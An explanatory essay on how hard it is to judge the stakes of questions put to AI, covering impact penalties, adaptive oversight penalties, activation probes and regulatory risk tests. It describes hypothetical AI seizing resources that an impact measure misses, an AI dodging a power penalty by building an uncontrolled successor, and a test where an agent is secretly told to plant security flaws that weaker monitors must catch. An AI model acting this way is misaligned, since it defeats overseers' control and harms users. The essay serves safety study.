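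In November, Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic that would improve the best proven limit on the number of steps needed to factor a number using random choices, which had stood since 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the proof still has to be examined, and that the paper doesn't show a practical way to break RSA. For a 2,048-bit number, a common RSA key size, the old limit is about 10^44 steps and the new one is about 10^1,921, ignoring smaller terms in the formulas. The new limit is lower only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits.

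Both papers answer "yes" to some version of the question, and neither let anyone read a bank's messages. Someone who had classed the question as dangerous would have been wrong about these two answers, but the next answer could do serious harm even if the question had been classed as harmless pure mathematics.

A "yes" with no immediate practical use might still matter later. ENTER.CO's *La "bomba" de la IA que podría romper el cifrado de internet* explains that a method needing n^10,000 steps would be useless against real encryption keys, but that more efficient methods usually follow once somebody proves a problem can be solved in polynomial time.

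In late November 2026, a rumour spread about that kind of "yes". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces it to a blog comment by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who had heard that one or more AI companies had found a fast way to factor. Aaronson did not know how much to believe it. Others repeated it, and many people on social media came to expect that most of the world's encryption was about to fail.

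The paper that Anthropic released on 30 November described an attack on lattice-based encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. One independent researcher who reviewed the work said it was surprising as a matter of theory. Anyone who did not expect the result could hardly have judged its stakes before the question was asked.

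Users could try to work with average stakes instead. Suppose a practical factoring method would do £1 trillion of damage. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, the average damage from asking is £1 million. If the chance is one in a hundred, it is £10 billion. To estimate the average, users need to know how likely the AI is to find a method, which is most of what they wanted to ask.

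### What counts as impact

Designers might try to avoid judging the stakes of each question in advance by building an AI that avoids large effects of every kind, but they would need a definition of impact that a machine can apply. Counting every physical change would not work, because any act rearranges atoms and the differences spread.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an AI that maximises u − μR, where u is its success at a task and μR is a penalty for its impact. Most of their paper is about what R should measure. R compares the world in which the AI is turned on with one in which it stays off. To make it a real possibility that the AI stays off, they suggest sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

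Complete descriptions of the two worlds could never match, since only one contains a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of figures, such as the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, and treat worlds with the same figures as the same. The list leaves out anything tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use. The AI estimates how likely each combination of figures is with the AI on and with it off, so nobody has to measure them. In the simplest version, R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination.

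Armstrong and Levinstein want R, their measure of an AI's impact, to cover millions or billions of figures, because an AI could easily keep a few steady while it took over everything else. But with so many figures, the simplest version of R, which takes the largest change in the probability of any combination of them, can miss a catastrophe. Suppose the list has 40 yes-or-no facts that are as unpredictable as coin tosses, plus whether anyone is alive. The 40 facts have about a trillion combinations, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. If the AI kills everyone and leaves the other facts alone, no combination of all 41 facts changes in probability by more than about one in a trillion, so R is almost zero. Adding up all the changes would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of their formula. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and anyone relying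 on R would have to find every mistake like it.

The definition also has to deal with luck. If apricots sway a capricious voter and so decide an election, they still count as low impact, because nobody could have predicted the effect. Each candidate's estimated chance of winning is the same whether the AI is on or off, so the apricots add nothing to R.

An AI's suggestion to eat apricots for breakfast would have a high impact if the AI could predict how a voter would react to them. Impact in this sense depends on how much the AI can foresee, so a person can't judge it from the question alone. "What should I have for breakfast?" is a minor question to put to a friend, but its stakes are less clear if the AI answering it knows how a million voters will react to what they eat.

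### A penalty that no setting makes safe

Even with a good definition of R, somebody has to choose μ, which sets how heavily impact counts against success. If μ is too small, the AI will accept a huge impact for a slightly better result. If μ is too large, it will do nothing. There may be no value in between at which the AI is both useful and safe.

Imagine an AI with three plans. It can do nothing, do the job as intended, or seize extra resources to do the job perfectly.

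| Plan | Success, u | Measured impact, R | Measured impact if R misses most of the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the job as intended | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Seize resources | 1 | 0.5 | 0.011 |

In the first case, any μ between about 0.2 and 90 makes the AI do the job as intended. At μ = 10, for example, the intended plan scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the seizure scores 1 − 5 = −4.

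In the second case, the AI has found a way to seize resources that hardly shows up in R. The intended plan is better than the seizure only if μ is above 100, and better than doing nothing only if μ is below 90, so no value of μ makes it the best option. If the designers start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI does something, it will seize the resources when μ falls just below 91.

### Later measures

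*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews what researchers tried next. Much of the difficulty was in choosing which world to compare against. If the AI compares the present with the moment it started, it has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own past actions, even when people have come to depend on them. If it compares acting with doing nothing from now on, a self-driving car halfway round a bend will treat a crash as the default outcome.

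Users who judge a question's stakes themselves must also choose what to compare asking it with. If a rival company would have asked its own AI the same question two weeks later, asking first only brings the answer forward by two weeks, though it might change a great deal compared with a world in which nobody ever asks.

Researchers also looked for better ways to measure the difference between two worlds. Relative reachability penalises an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, so breaking a vase brings a larger penalty than moving it. Attainable utility preservation penalises any increase or decrease in the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which discourages it from gaining power as well as from breaking things. Both measures concern what the AI itself can do, and Naiff and Goel describe how the AI can get around the second by building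 another AI, outside its control, that gains the power instead.

Any measure of impact also has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI realises that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

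### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty as the system runs, based on what has just gone wrong, rather than setting it in advance. At each step, a capable AI proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing, and scores them by its own preferences. Weaker models, the overseers, then score every action. The penalty for an action, Δ, is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the capable AI's own score and λ plays the same role as μ.

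After each action, the system receives a score from 0 to 1 for the harm the action did, and changes λ by η × (harm − α). Here α is the average harm that the users will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, an action that does the maximum harm raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one that does the maximum harm, so λ stays level overall when one action in 20 does the maximum harm and the rest do none, which is an average harm of 0.05.

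Overman and Bayati proved that the average harm over the first n actions is at most

α + (G/η + 1)/n,

where G is the gap between the starting value of λ and a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. If G = 3 and η = 0.3, the second term is 11/n. That allows 11 extra harmful actions in total, however long the system runs. The guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses the situations. It does assume that the default never does any harm and that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it.

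The test used 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, with low, medium and high effort. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every patch. Each copy saw only four other, randomly chosen files from the project and did not know what kind of flaw to expect. The low-effort patch served as the default.

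| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The share of flawed patches stayed close to the target, as expected from the theory. But at a target of 5 per cent, the system solved about seven more issues than the default did and accepted 15 patches with security flaws, a trade few companies would want.

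The method did better on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can lie, steal and betray. With a target of 10 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

In the software test, the system also received immediate feedback on whether the patch it had chosen was flawed. A company would usually find out much later, if at all. Overman and Bayati show that if feedback can arrive up to D actions late, the guarantee allows up to D more harmful actions. This hardly matters if D is 10, but a hidden flaw might go unnoticed for 10,000 patches.

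The method relies on experience of harm instead of a judgement about stakes, so users must be able to survive the harm and learn from it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A practical factoring method, for example, would have to appear only once to cause harm.

### Sorting questions in practice

Organisations can't wait for a perfect definition, so some of them sort uses of AI by rough signs of what is at stake. Classifiers that read a language model's internal activity can do this automatically with little computing. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained small classifiers of this kind, called probes, to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on artificial examples and tested them on real ones. The probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language models given the same task, and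 needed roughly a millionth of the computing. The researchers suggested using them as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that needs more computing.

A filter that blocks high-stakes questions can catch most of them, yet the few it misses can still carry more risk than all the low-stakes questions combined. Suppose people ask a million questions, of which a thousand have stakes of £1 million each and the rest have stakes of £10 each. A filter that catches 98 per cent of the thousand misses 20. Those 20 put £20 million at stake, about twice as much as the 999,000 low-stakes questions combined.

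A probe also responds to what a conversation appears to be about. A question about chest pain contains clear signs that the stakes are high, but a request to improve a bound in number theory might look like homework even if the answer would have serious consequences.

Regulators instead ask what people will do with the answer. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. Under the guidance, a model's risk depends on how much it influences a decision, relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. In one example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which patients can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Both the model's influence and the consequence are high. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of a drug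 is. A wrong volume could be serious, but the model has less influence because the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials before release.

The EU's AI Act normally treats AI systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but a system in these areas that builds profiles of individual people is always treated as high-risk.

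The company that supplies the system makes this assessment itself and must document it before selling the system, although it has an interest in the result. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed areas.

Both tests suit uses that people can describe in advance. A drug company, for example, knows that its model will help decide who goes home. But someone who asks a general-purpose AI an open question may not know what the answer can be used for until they read it.

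### Who decides that a question is minor?

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) has the same gap. Its limit on total loss is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the AI can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake, and someone has to establish that first. One reader wondered in the comments whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in the real world.

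Sorting questions by their stakes is itself a high-stakes task whenever some of them might be dangerous. If people wrongly judge a question to be minor, they let an untrusted AI answer it, and the loss can be as large as the question's true stakes. Asking a second AI to do the sorting leads to a regress, because people then have to trust that AI with a high-stakes question.

Treating every doubtful question as dangerous makes the regress less harmful, because a mistake then usually means losing only a useful answer. But this rule would probably forbid questions about bounds in number theory and much other mathematics, and it still depends on the sorter recognizing which questions are doubtful.

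The best reply is to limit what anyone can do with an answer instead of relying on the classification. For example, the company that asks an AI which supplier should get an order for office chairs can give its buyer a payment card with a £1,000 limit. The company then cannot lose more than that on an order placed with the card, even if the AI recommends a bad supplier, a fraudulent one or the wrong product, so nobody has to decide whether the question was minor. Similarly, an engineer can run an AI's code on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

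Somebody still has to decide that £1,000 is a tolerable loss and that the card is the only way to spend money. This is much easier than sorting questions, because it concerns an ordinary payment card, people can test it, and one decision covers every question the buyer asks. In the terms of the drug regulator's guidance, the company reduces the AI's influence and does not have to predict the consequences of each answer. The limit doesn't protect the buyer from an answer that manipulates whoever reads it, so it works best alongside a short list of permitted answers.

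Factoring is a harder case, because the answer is dangerous as soon as the wrong person knows it. Once a method is published, nothing like a card limit can cap the harm. People can control who sees a result first, as Anthropic did when it shared drafts of its November papers with independent cryptographers and the US government. But Anthropic didn't answer the rumours in the meantime, and secrecy doesn't help if a rival finds the same method.

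People can also make the answer matter less before anyone asks the question. After Anthropic's announcement, a group of cryptographers recommended combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. According to NPR, they also advised building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails. If banks had done both, they could respond to a practical factoring method with an urgent software update, without having had to guess beforehand whether such a method exists.
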